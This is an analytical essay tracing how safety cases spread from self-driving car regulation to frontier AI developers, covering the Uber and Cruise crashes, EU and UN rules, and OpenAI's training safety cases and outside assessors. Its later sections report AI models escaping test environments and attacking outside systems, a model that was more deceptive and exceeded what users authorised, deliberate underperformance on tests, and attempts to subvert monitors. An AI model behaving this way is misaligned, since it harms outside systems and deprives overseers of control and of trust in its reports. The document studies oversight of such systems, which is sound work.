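The Tempe crash had a clear effect on Uber. The company overhauled its testing within nine months and published its safety case framework seven months after that.

The crash had much less effect on California's rules. The state's first regulations for driverless cars took effect on 2 April 2018, 15 days after Herzberg died. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists the main safety provisions of the 2018 rules, which include a stated operational design domain, protection against cyberattacks and annual disengagement reports, but no safety case. The DMV would have had little time to rewrite the rules after the crash, but if the crash had convinced it that safety cases were needed, it probably would not have waited another eight years to require them.

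Another crash led only to a repair. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Tiny rounding differences had made a diagnostic check report a false position error, the automated driving system switched itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV revoked the company's permit, Pony.ai corrected the code, and by late 2022 it could test again with a safety driver. Koopman and Wagner had warned about shutdowns like this in 2016, but regulators addressed only one fault at one company.

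Cruise's crash did change the law, mostly on enforcement. Before 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The DMV can now order such a cut, limit the roads, weather or hours in which a company operates, or require a safety driver. The freeway ban on Waymo was a restriction of this kind. The California State Assembly paper notes that the new powers mirror the steps the DMV took with Cruise.

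The DMV issued its first draft of the new rules in August 2024, ten months after it suspended Cruise. The timing suggests the crash added urgency, but it doesn't show that it was why the department asked for safety cases. Waymo had published its own safety methods in 2020 without a comparable crash, so a company did not need one to move toward safety cases.

### Insurers priced the risk afterwards

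Insurers pay for crashes, so they have a reason to want proof of safety before covering a fleet. California has required $5 million of coverage for test cars since 2014, which gave any insurer that provided it some leverage.

The best-known insurance evidence came much later, in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), which examined liability claims from 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, supplied a benchmark for human drivers, based on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, and the researchers adjusted it to the areas where Waymo drives.

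| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with human drivers in recent models with modern driver assistance, which helps answer the objection that Waymo only looks good next to old cars. Unlike Waymo's crash comparisons, liability claims depend on who was at fault, so they are a better measure of the harm its cars cause.

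Two injury claims are a small sample, and both were still open. But even if Waymo's true average over that distance were seven, the reduction would be about 73%. With that average, the chance of seeing two or fewer claims would be only 3%. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, though Swiss Re would lose money if it misjudged such risks.

The study appeared more than four years after UL 4600, and it measures insurance claims, not the quality of a safety argument. An insurer sat on the UL 4600 panel, but no insurer seems to have publicly made a safety case a condition of cover, though these contracts are usually private. Insurers also have less reason than regulators to read a safety case, because a policy with a $5 million limit caps the insurer's loss, while nothing caps the harm to the public. On the public evidence, insurers priced the risk after others had decided how to argue for safety.

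### Approval before sale in Europe and Britain

In the European Union, a manufacturer cannot sell a type of vehicle until a government authority has examined and approved it, a process called type approval. The 2022 regulation applies this process to fully automated vehicles that work within a set area, drive a fixed route between hubs, or park themselves.

Under the regulation, the manufacturer has to explain its "safety concept", meaning how the design keeps people safe with and without faults. The authority then spot-checks whether the supporting argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the engineers built what the documents describe. The regulation doesn't use the term "safety case" but requires much the same thing. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system certificate, which an authority grants after an audit and which lasts at most three years.

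UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, but the European regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night. A manufacturer may choose another measure if it can show that its vehicles add no risk compared with human drivers in similar services, but most of the evidence would still have to be indirect.

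Some of the tests are much more specific. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. If another vehicle cuts in and the car is closing on it at 60 km/h, the car must avoid any crash that is at least 1.64 seconds away. The 1.64-second figure is based on the car starting to brake after 0.1 seconds and reaching a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. Regulators chose these values, as Mobileye had wanted.

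The regulation covered part of what went wrong at Cruise 14 months before it happened. After a collision, a car must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, and may not resume normal operation until its own checks or an operator confirm that it is safe. But these rules might not have helped the woman under the car, because Cruise's software was trying to reach a minimal risk condition when the car dragged her.

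These rules have applied to a limited market. Europalov, a Norwegian database of European law, lists a cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The Commission lifted the cap for automated parking in March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles meant to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents and makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold it. The Law Commissions, which advise on reforming British law, recommended that offence in January 2022, before the Cruise case. They also wanted companies to submit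 a safety case. The Act leaves later regulations to specify what evidence companies must provide, and the government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### The two United Nations instruments

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted nearly identical rules under two treaties with different members.

| | Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
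|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Vote | More than half of the 62 parties took part, all in favour | 13 countries in favour, including the United States, China and Canada |
| Effect | Countries recognise one another's approvals | Each country decides whether and how to put it into its own law |
| When it applies | 30 January 2027, unless too many parties object | When a country adopts it domestically |

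An AFP report in The Korea Herald gives the voting figures and says the European Union, Japan and Britain also backed the rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but Regulation 185 cannot take effect that soon. The United Nations notified its parties on 30 July and gave them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object, or at least 13 of the 62.

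Both instruments ask a manufacturer for three main things:

- **A safety case.** The manufacturer must present claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the benchmark as a competent and careful human driver.
- **A safety management system.** It must cover development, production and the years after sale, and auditors must be able to check it.
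- **In-service reporting.** The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate what goes wrong, report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities, and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards.

Vehicles must also record safety data. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no numerical performance requirements in the January draft. One rule is that the system "shall not cause a collision", which gives a tester little to measure. Japan's delegate explained that the drafts rely more on these three elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

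Much therefore depends on which authority reviews the safety case. Under Regulation 185, a car that one country approves can be sold in the others without further checks, so a weak review in one country could affect road safety in dozens. A manufacturer might also seek approval from the least demanding authority. The forum has been drafting guidance on interpretation, which should help authorities reach similar judgements.

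Delegates were already finding gaps in the rules in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British paper that identified requirements with no way to assess them. Japan asked how to handle systems in which a single network performs the whole driving task, because it can be hard to find out why such a network made a mistake. Salay and colleagues had warned about this design in 2017. The motoring federation FIA called the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

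China has moved faster to put rules into national law. Its delegate said in January that the rules built on the United Nations draft and added detail. GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 30 July China published a mandatory standard that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

### Self-certification in the United States

An American manufacturer does not need federal approval before it sells a car. It certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA can test cars on the market and order a recall if they don't comply or prove defective. This works reasonably well for brakes, because the standard specifies the test. Federal law requires such standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley points out, but "no unreasonable risk" is a matter of judgement.

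Self-certification also means that no federal official has to examine a company's safety case before its cars go on sale. The American vote in Geneva does not change this by itself, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

NHTSA has started with voluntary guidance. It opened a docket for public comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to keep it open for a year. The GlobalAutoRegs summary of the agency's presentation lists possible chapters on safety cases, safety management systems and monitoring after deployment. Congress is also considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state rules with a federal framework.

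In the meantime, California's permits are a kind of approval before use. A manufacturer must give the DMV a "comprehensive description" of its safety case and explain how the evidence supports it, but need not hand over all the evidence, which the department considers too technical and voluminous. A reviewer of the robotaxi's case for pedestrians at night might therefore see the claim that fewer than one in 50 late detections leads to a collision, but not the simulations behind it.

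The California DMV says it prescribes no single standard because it recognises several valid approaches. Companies must instead state which standards and methods they used. After comments from stakeholders, the department removed the words "completed" and "compliance with" from its definition, since a company should keep revising its safety case for as long as the system is in use.

California also requires test miles. The minimum for each phase is 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, of which 100,000 must be driven in the state. The California State Assembly paper says the earlier rules did not require companies to progress through the phases in this way, so the state introduced the mileage minimum and the safety case together. An official can check the mileage without expertise in machine learning.

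### Which cause did what

Engineers and standards bodies supplied the method, and had developed its main parts before the first pedestrian death, in Tempe. European regulators later used their distinctions. Without that work, the crash might have led to driving tests, more reporting or a ban, but regulators probably could not have developed the idea of SOTIF on their own in the months that followed.

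Crashes created urgency mainly where they happened. The Tempe crash changed Uber, and Cruise's crash shaped California's enforcement powers, but neither explains why the United Nations acted in 2026. Market growth is a better explanation. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles, and the UN forum wanted to keep different national rules from blocking sales.

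Regulators have made safety cases binding, or are about to, but companies started using the method first. Uber, Waymo and Aurora had all published safety methods or frameworks before the European regulation. But a voluntary safety case depends on a company being willing to write one and act on it, so it is a poor safeguard against the companies that most need checking.

The industry's preferences probably mattered as well. A safety case without a fixed pass mark lets companies keep their own designs and choose much of their evidence. The carmakers' association welcomed the United Nations rules, and companies helped write most of the standards. Regulators had good technical reasons to accept this approach, but it would probably have spread more slowly if manufacturers had opposed it.

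The dates for SOTIF are the firmest part of this account, and the role of insurers is the least certain. Several discoveries would change it:

- ISO records showing that SOTIF began in response to an earlier crash, such as the fatal Tesla crash in Florida in May 2016, would give crashes part of the credit for the method.
- Insurance contracts from before 2020 that required a safety case would mean that insurers had driven the change in private.
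- Internal documents showing that Waymo or Aurora adopted safety cases because they expected regulation would make regulators an earlier cause.
- A DMV draft from before October 2023 that already required a safety case would suggest that Cruise's crash affected only the enforcement powers.

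## What frontier AI developers have taken up so far

OpenAI published its first policy on dangerous model capabilities in December 2023. Less than three years later, it wrote that a developer should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, ideally in a full safety case. In the meantime, researchers had proposed safety cases for frontier AI, and safety engineers had objected to their approach. By December 2026, outsiders had begun to check OpenAI's work, but one of them was already arguing with the company about how much access it was given.

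### From test scores to safety frameworks

Developers of language models at first offered mainly two kinds of safety evidence. Benchmark scores show how often a model gives acceptable answers to a fixed set of questions. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make the model do something harmful. Both have some value, but a thousand hours of red-teaming without a dangerous answer means little unless the reader knows how skilled the testers were and what they tried.

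In 2023 developers began publishing frontier safety frameworks, which tie measured capabilities to required safeguards. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises OpenAI's first one. OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. It would first train the model further to bring out those capabilities, then score it with and without safeguards. The post favours the approach but expresses hope that OpenAI will lower its thresholds.

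METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. They were vaguer about outside checks, with developers saying only that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did in February 2026. Its policy now centres on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

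The developer usually decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, too. In 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed that models had escaped their test environments and attacked outside computer systems, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that on a plain reading OpenAI's models had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in the company's own framework. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this and said it was conducting a review.

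Even if a framework sets its thresholds honestly, it can require a test without explaining why a model that passes is safe. A safety case is supposed to provide that explanation.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Two proposals from 2024 set the terms for most later work. Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

- Inability: the model cannot do the harmful thing, even with no safeguards.
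- Control: the safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could do it but consistently behaves well.
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges the system safe.

Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment decisions and on catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues also covered development, including training and fine-tuning, so an early version of the safety case already applied before a model was finished.

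The inability argument is the simplest, and in 2024 developers largely relied on it, whether or not they stated it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues made it explicit for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024).

### A template for cyber inability

The template's main claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable", because they thought nobody could reliably connect test results to a numerical level of risk.

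They first divide attacks into conventional ones, which developers can list and test for, and novel ones, which they cannot. For conventional attacks, the developer describes who might attack, how, and what they would target. In the worked example, a person with no technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the next tier up, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

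Nobody can test this on a real power station, so the developer uses capture-the-flag challenges instead. These are hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text, which makes them easy to grade. The argument then depends on a series of claims, and Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", or ways each claim could fail.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
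| The developer has picked the right attacks to worry about | Outside review of the list | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| A model that fails the puzzles would fail at the real task | Expert opinion, and experiments with people of different skill | The developer may choose puzzles its model does badly on |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Several rounds of prompting, added tools, fine-tuning, independent review of transcripts | Some states have better training data, or the model underperforms deliberately |
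| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case, a procedure for taking the model offline | Harm may come too fast, or the company may be reluctant to withdraw its product |

The template's main achievement is that each row is easier to challenge than a bare statement that the model "passed its cyber evaluation". The template also shows how much depends on the second and third rows. Suppose a model attempts 60 similar puzzles once each and solves none. By the zero-failure formula, a reader can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 5%. But at a 5% success rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time, so the developer would have to test repeated attempts or explain why they don't matter.

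Goemans and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their template. They think experiments with real people are the best way to set the thresholds, but such experiments are expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than criminals. The template also treats every claim as either true or false. If a safety case needed five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the whole argument would have only a 77% chance of holding. They say the core challenge may be completeness, because a developer can always ask whether it has missed a kind of attack.

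The template also assumes that if a model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones. That is plausible for people, who generally learn the basics first, but a model may fail at the easy ones and still help with harder ones.

A bigger problem is that the inability argument may no longer work for the strongest models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. A developer can hardly argue that such a model is unable to help a novice. It has to argue instead that its safeguards work or that the model behaves well, and in 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered both arguments less well understood than inability.

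### The safety engineers' response

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York examined this literature in 2026. They called it immensely influential but complained that it had used the name and prestige of safety cases while neglecting the methods behind them. They argued that if none of those methods carried over, the success of safety cases in other industries would be no reason to use them for AI.

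Feakins and colleagues mainly object that much of the frontier AI work covers only whether tests of an existing model have found anything wrong with it. They want a safety case to begin with the design, as in aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A developer following their approach might consider which dangerous material to leave out of the training data, or whether a new design would hide the model's reasoning, before spending money on training.

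The complaint is justified for the cyber template, which contains almost nothing about how developers built the model, but less so for the literature as a whole. Buhl and colleagues included development, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, and Goemans and colleagues expected later safety cases to inform decisions about whether to start or continue training.

They also object to splitting a safety case into parts, such as a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the others. For example, a developer that leaves dangerous biological information in the training data needs stronger safeguards later. They criticise a suggestion that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems, and think the reverse may be true. This seems right, since a control argument depends on staff responding to alarms.

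Feakins and colleagues also object to the last row of the table above, where the template attaches evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. This is a real weakness, because a monitoring plan is evidence that the developer might notice an attack, not that the attack would do little harm. The missing argument would have to be something like "we can detect a novel attack and shut off access before it causes serious damage". A critic could ask how quickly the company had done this in practice. The argument would fail for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies. Goemans and colleagues mention both problems as defeaters but leave the answers to a fuller safety case.

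Some of the other complaints are weaker. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning good arguments into hard standards, which Feakins and colleagues reject because safety cases should stay flexible. But UL 4600 shows that a standard can list what a safety case must address without dictating the answers. Clymer and colleagues also wanted reviewers to read a "risk case", a document arguing that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This usefully corrects the history, but it doesn't show that a written counter-argument is a bad idea.

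Feakins and colleagues offer an alternative that starts from hazards. The developer tries to eliminate each hazard, reduces what it can't eliminate, and records who accepts the remaining risk. In their example, the developer can't remove all the information about chemical and biological weapons from the training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named person in the company then has to accept the remaining risk.

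This gives managers a clearer record of their decisions than test scores would, but it doesn't measure the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues admit that frontier AI lacks the established standards that other industries use to derive their safety requirements. Their example is a sketch based on published research, so it has not been tried on a real model.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

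In 2026, OpenAI took up the question at an earlier stage, during training. That August, after the testing incidents, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its outputs.) Help Net Security reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend.

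On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

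The guidelines are more specific than this caveat suggests. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the steps:

1. The training team argues that the run is safe, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
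3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
4. If an urgent safety alert goes unanswered for too long, training pauses automatically. If somebody discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company pauses every run it affects.

The dissent report is close to the risk case that Feakins and colleagues dismissed, and it is a sensible protection against confirmation bias. It might also have led to earlier warnings being formally considered. DT Next reports that months before the incidents, two employees told OpenAI executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. A dissent report would have brought the warning to people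 with a veto, although they too would have been executives at a company trying to meet a release date.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines would be a big improvement on OpenAI's current practice if the company fully implemented them. thezvi wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, and wanted OpenAI to count attempted breaches as incidents even when its safeguards stopped them. Counting failed attempts is particularly useful because they are more common than successful ones and would give an earlier warning.

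OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that three days later, on 1 October, the company resumed training its most capable models after a further pause, with no internet access. It also reports that every task where a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification. By 18 November, OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

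OpenAI has published the guidelines and a description of the process, but apparently no completed safety case, so readers can't tell how strong the arguments are or whether anyone has used a veto. The best public evidence that its standards affect decisions is that it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. OpenAI gave up a product, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal decision about a model that users would not have liked.

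David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, doubted that the company had changed enough. He resigned and wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", The Business Times reported in October. He objected to "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems appear, and wanted precautions more like those in aviation and nuclear power.

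### Outside assessors

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by hiring a weak auditor or none at all.

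Altman had already promised more than that when he pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's September commitment to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had sued the company the same week over its safety record, and that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the accord.

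| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside the company |
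| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Of the four assessors, Transluce is best placed to judge whether the evidence in OpenAI's safety cases supports the argument, because its access includes documents from them. But none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An assessor could therefore find that a test was well designed without learning whether anyone had ignored its result.

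The rules on what Apollo Research can publish about its work with OpenAI are better than those for UL 4600, under which the public may never hear of an assessment. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work.

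Apollo used that right within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the evaluation to part of one model's training. OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that assessors could see the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more.

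Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to say who is right. The narrower scope would matter a great deal, because one of the claims Apollo is meant to assess is that models have not tried to subvert controls while employees were using them, and Apollo can't check that from the records of a training run. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expects that Apollo will have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

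Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, while the researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had co-written the cyber inability template.

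Before the pilot, METR had investigated one of the year's incidents and had recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors. METR and OpenAI had also provisionally agreed on a broader test. But by early December no outsider appears to have published a judgement on a complete OpenAI safety case, and no date had been announced for Apollo's final report.

Common rules will take longer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes an OpenAI proposal to require every developer to show adequate safeguards before its models exceed each of a series of capability limits. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not proposed an exact limit or said how a developer would pass the check.

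## Where the comparison with frontier AI holds and where it fails

OpenAI began requiring safety cases after its models had attacked outside systems, much as Uber published its safety case framework after the Tempe crash. If the similarity is more than a coincidence, the history of automated driving should predict some of what AI developers, critics and governments do next. The predictions should fail where frontier models differ from cars in ways that affect a safety argument.

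### Arguments for and against the precedent

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, made a strong case for treating self-driving cars as a precedent for AI in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argued that driving software and large language models both guess from past data and fail in ways that are hard to predict. In March 2023, for example, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected laser data that showed the true position. Cummings concluded that companies should not police themselves, and that regulators should set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits.

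She also wrote that a language model may give you nonsense, whereas a self-driving car can kill you. That contrast is much weaker now that models can act on computer systems, which strengthens her case for regulation.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a similar argument about military uses. It argues that foundation models (general models that others adapt) are "no exception" to established assurance frameworks and risk thresholds. It also says AI developers have replaced established safety methods and terms with ill-defined ones.

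*Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes an operational design domain for general AI but describes two limits on transferring safety methods to it. Engineers cannot quantify the new ways a learned model might fail as they can for control equipment, so it is hard to say how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf also found, as Salay and Czarnecki did, that many techniques for checking ordinary software don't work for learned models. Both limits apply to a network that detects pedestrians too, but the driving industry still adopted safety cases.

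McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, identify a difference more specific to frontier AI. Safety engineers usually assess a product for the setting where people will use it, while frontier developers mostly assess what a model can do, regardless of how it will be used. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it needs a limit on how hard it can press against a frail person, but in a factory, the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance.

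Assessing a part without knowing how it will be used is hard, even for simple products. An adviser on an electric motor that might be fitted to every wheel of a car, or only at the rear, found that analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

### Six predictions from the driving history

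The predictions below are inferences from the driving cases, not published forecasts. Most rest on one or two companies, so a success could be luck.

| Prediction | Basis in driving | Frontier AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A convenient count outlives its credibility | Leading companies rejected disengagement rates by 2020, but California collected them until 2026 | Holds so far |
| Harm during testing brings in safety management | Uber after Tempe | Holds |
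| The company that was hit adopts first | Uber's 2019 framework | Mostly fails |
| Critics and vendors write the standard together | UL 4600 | Too early to tell |
| Law follows the standard by about six years | UL 4600 in 2020, California and the United Nations in 2026 | Already fails in Europe |
| Even a sound argument fails if the company is not candid | Cruise | Not yet tested |

Eight years after RAND's calculation, Koopman (2024) still described arguing for safety through brute-force testing as "a pervasive narrative" in automated driving. McDermid and colleagues found a similar reliance on testing in frontier AI. They noted that attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeeded in tens of percent of cases in some evaluations, while safety engineers may aim for at most one failure in a million operations. Test scores remain a large part of AI developers' evidence. But developers could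 drop a discredited benchmark without waiting for a regulator, whereas California's regulations kept disengagement counts in use.

Harm during testing led both Uber and OpenAI to make more use of safety methods that already existed. Uber began building a safety management system after Herzberg's death, and OpenAI tightened its reviews of training after its 2026 incidents.

Google DeepMind already planned to use a safety case as one of its deployment controls when McDermid and colleagues reviewed its framework, well before the 2026 incidents. The prediction about who adopts first was weak to begin with, because Waymo published its safety methods in 2020 without having had a crash comparable to Cruise's, and Cruise apparently never published its safety case.

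**Who writes the standard.** Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, which could use work by independent researchers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a large catalogue for people who write standards for general-purpose AI. UL 4600's main author was a critic, and its panel included a consumer group. If only developers can vote in the new body, its standard may look more like *Safety First*, which set no test that a car could fail.

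**Timing of binding rules.** The six-year gap between standard and law is a rough figure, since the European Union adopted its automated driving rules just over two years after UL 4600. Frontier AI still has no settled engineering standard comparable to ISO 26262, as Feakins and colleagues noted, yet the European Union's AI Act already imposes duties on developers of the most capable models. In the United States, if a standard were published in 2027 and the gap were again about six years, binding rules would arrive in about 2033.

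Candour is probably more important for frontier AI than it was for Cruise. Cruise's crash happened on a public street, and the DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency. If a model tried to evade its monitors during training, there might be no witness outside the company. OpenAI's dispute with Apollo over access shows how much an assessor depends on the developer, though it does not show that OpenAI concealed anything.

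### Differences that make a safety case harder to write

The effects described in the rest of this comparison are also inferences, except where a named author draws them.

A robotaxi company can define an operational design domain for its cars, restricting them to certain streets, speeds and hours. But one person may use a general-purpose model to draft a wedding speech and then to repair a payroll system. Khlaaf argues that without an operational design domain, such models have so many applications that evaluating their risk is intractable. She wants a separate assessment for each intended use, and compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than a generic vehicle.

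Her proposed domain has 17 areas of application, from art to defence, and eight roles for the people involved, from end users to the people whose data the model processes. Those two lists alone give 136 combinations. The lists help a company with one application, but a developer that sells access to everyone would have to work through most of the combinations.

Buhl and colleagues think a safety case can cover widespread, open-ended use as long as it states who has access and with what safeguards. This works best for an inability argument, because if the model cannot help anyone cause harm, it does not matter who uses it. Stronger models need arguments about safeguards or good behaviour, which depend on who is using the model and what it is connected to. The lack of a defined operating domain is therefore a bigger problem for stronger models.

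Driving developers also have a human baseline, though Koopman warns that human crash rates vary with many factors and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. For cyberattacks, a frontier AI developer can compare what novices achieve with and without the model, but this only measures how much the model helps and doesn't establish how much help society should accept.

Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No traffic statistics or similar records supply such a number, so somebody has to choose it. ISO faces a milder version of this problem, since it defines unreasonable risk partly by "valid societal moral concepts". Feakins and colleagues observe that the usual risk calculation fails for the most extreme harms, because even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems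 to carry infinite severity. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which avoids the infinity, but someone must still judge what is reasonable.

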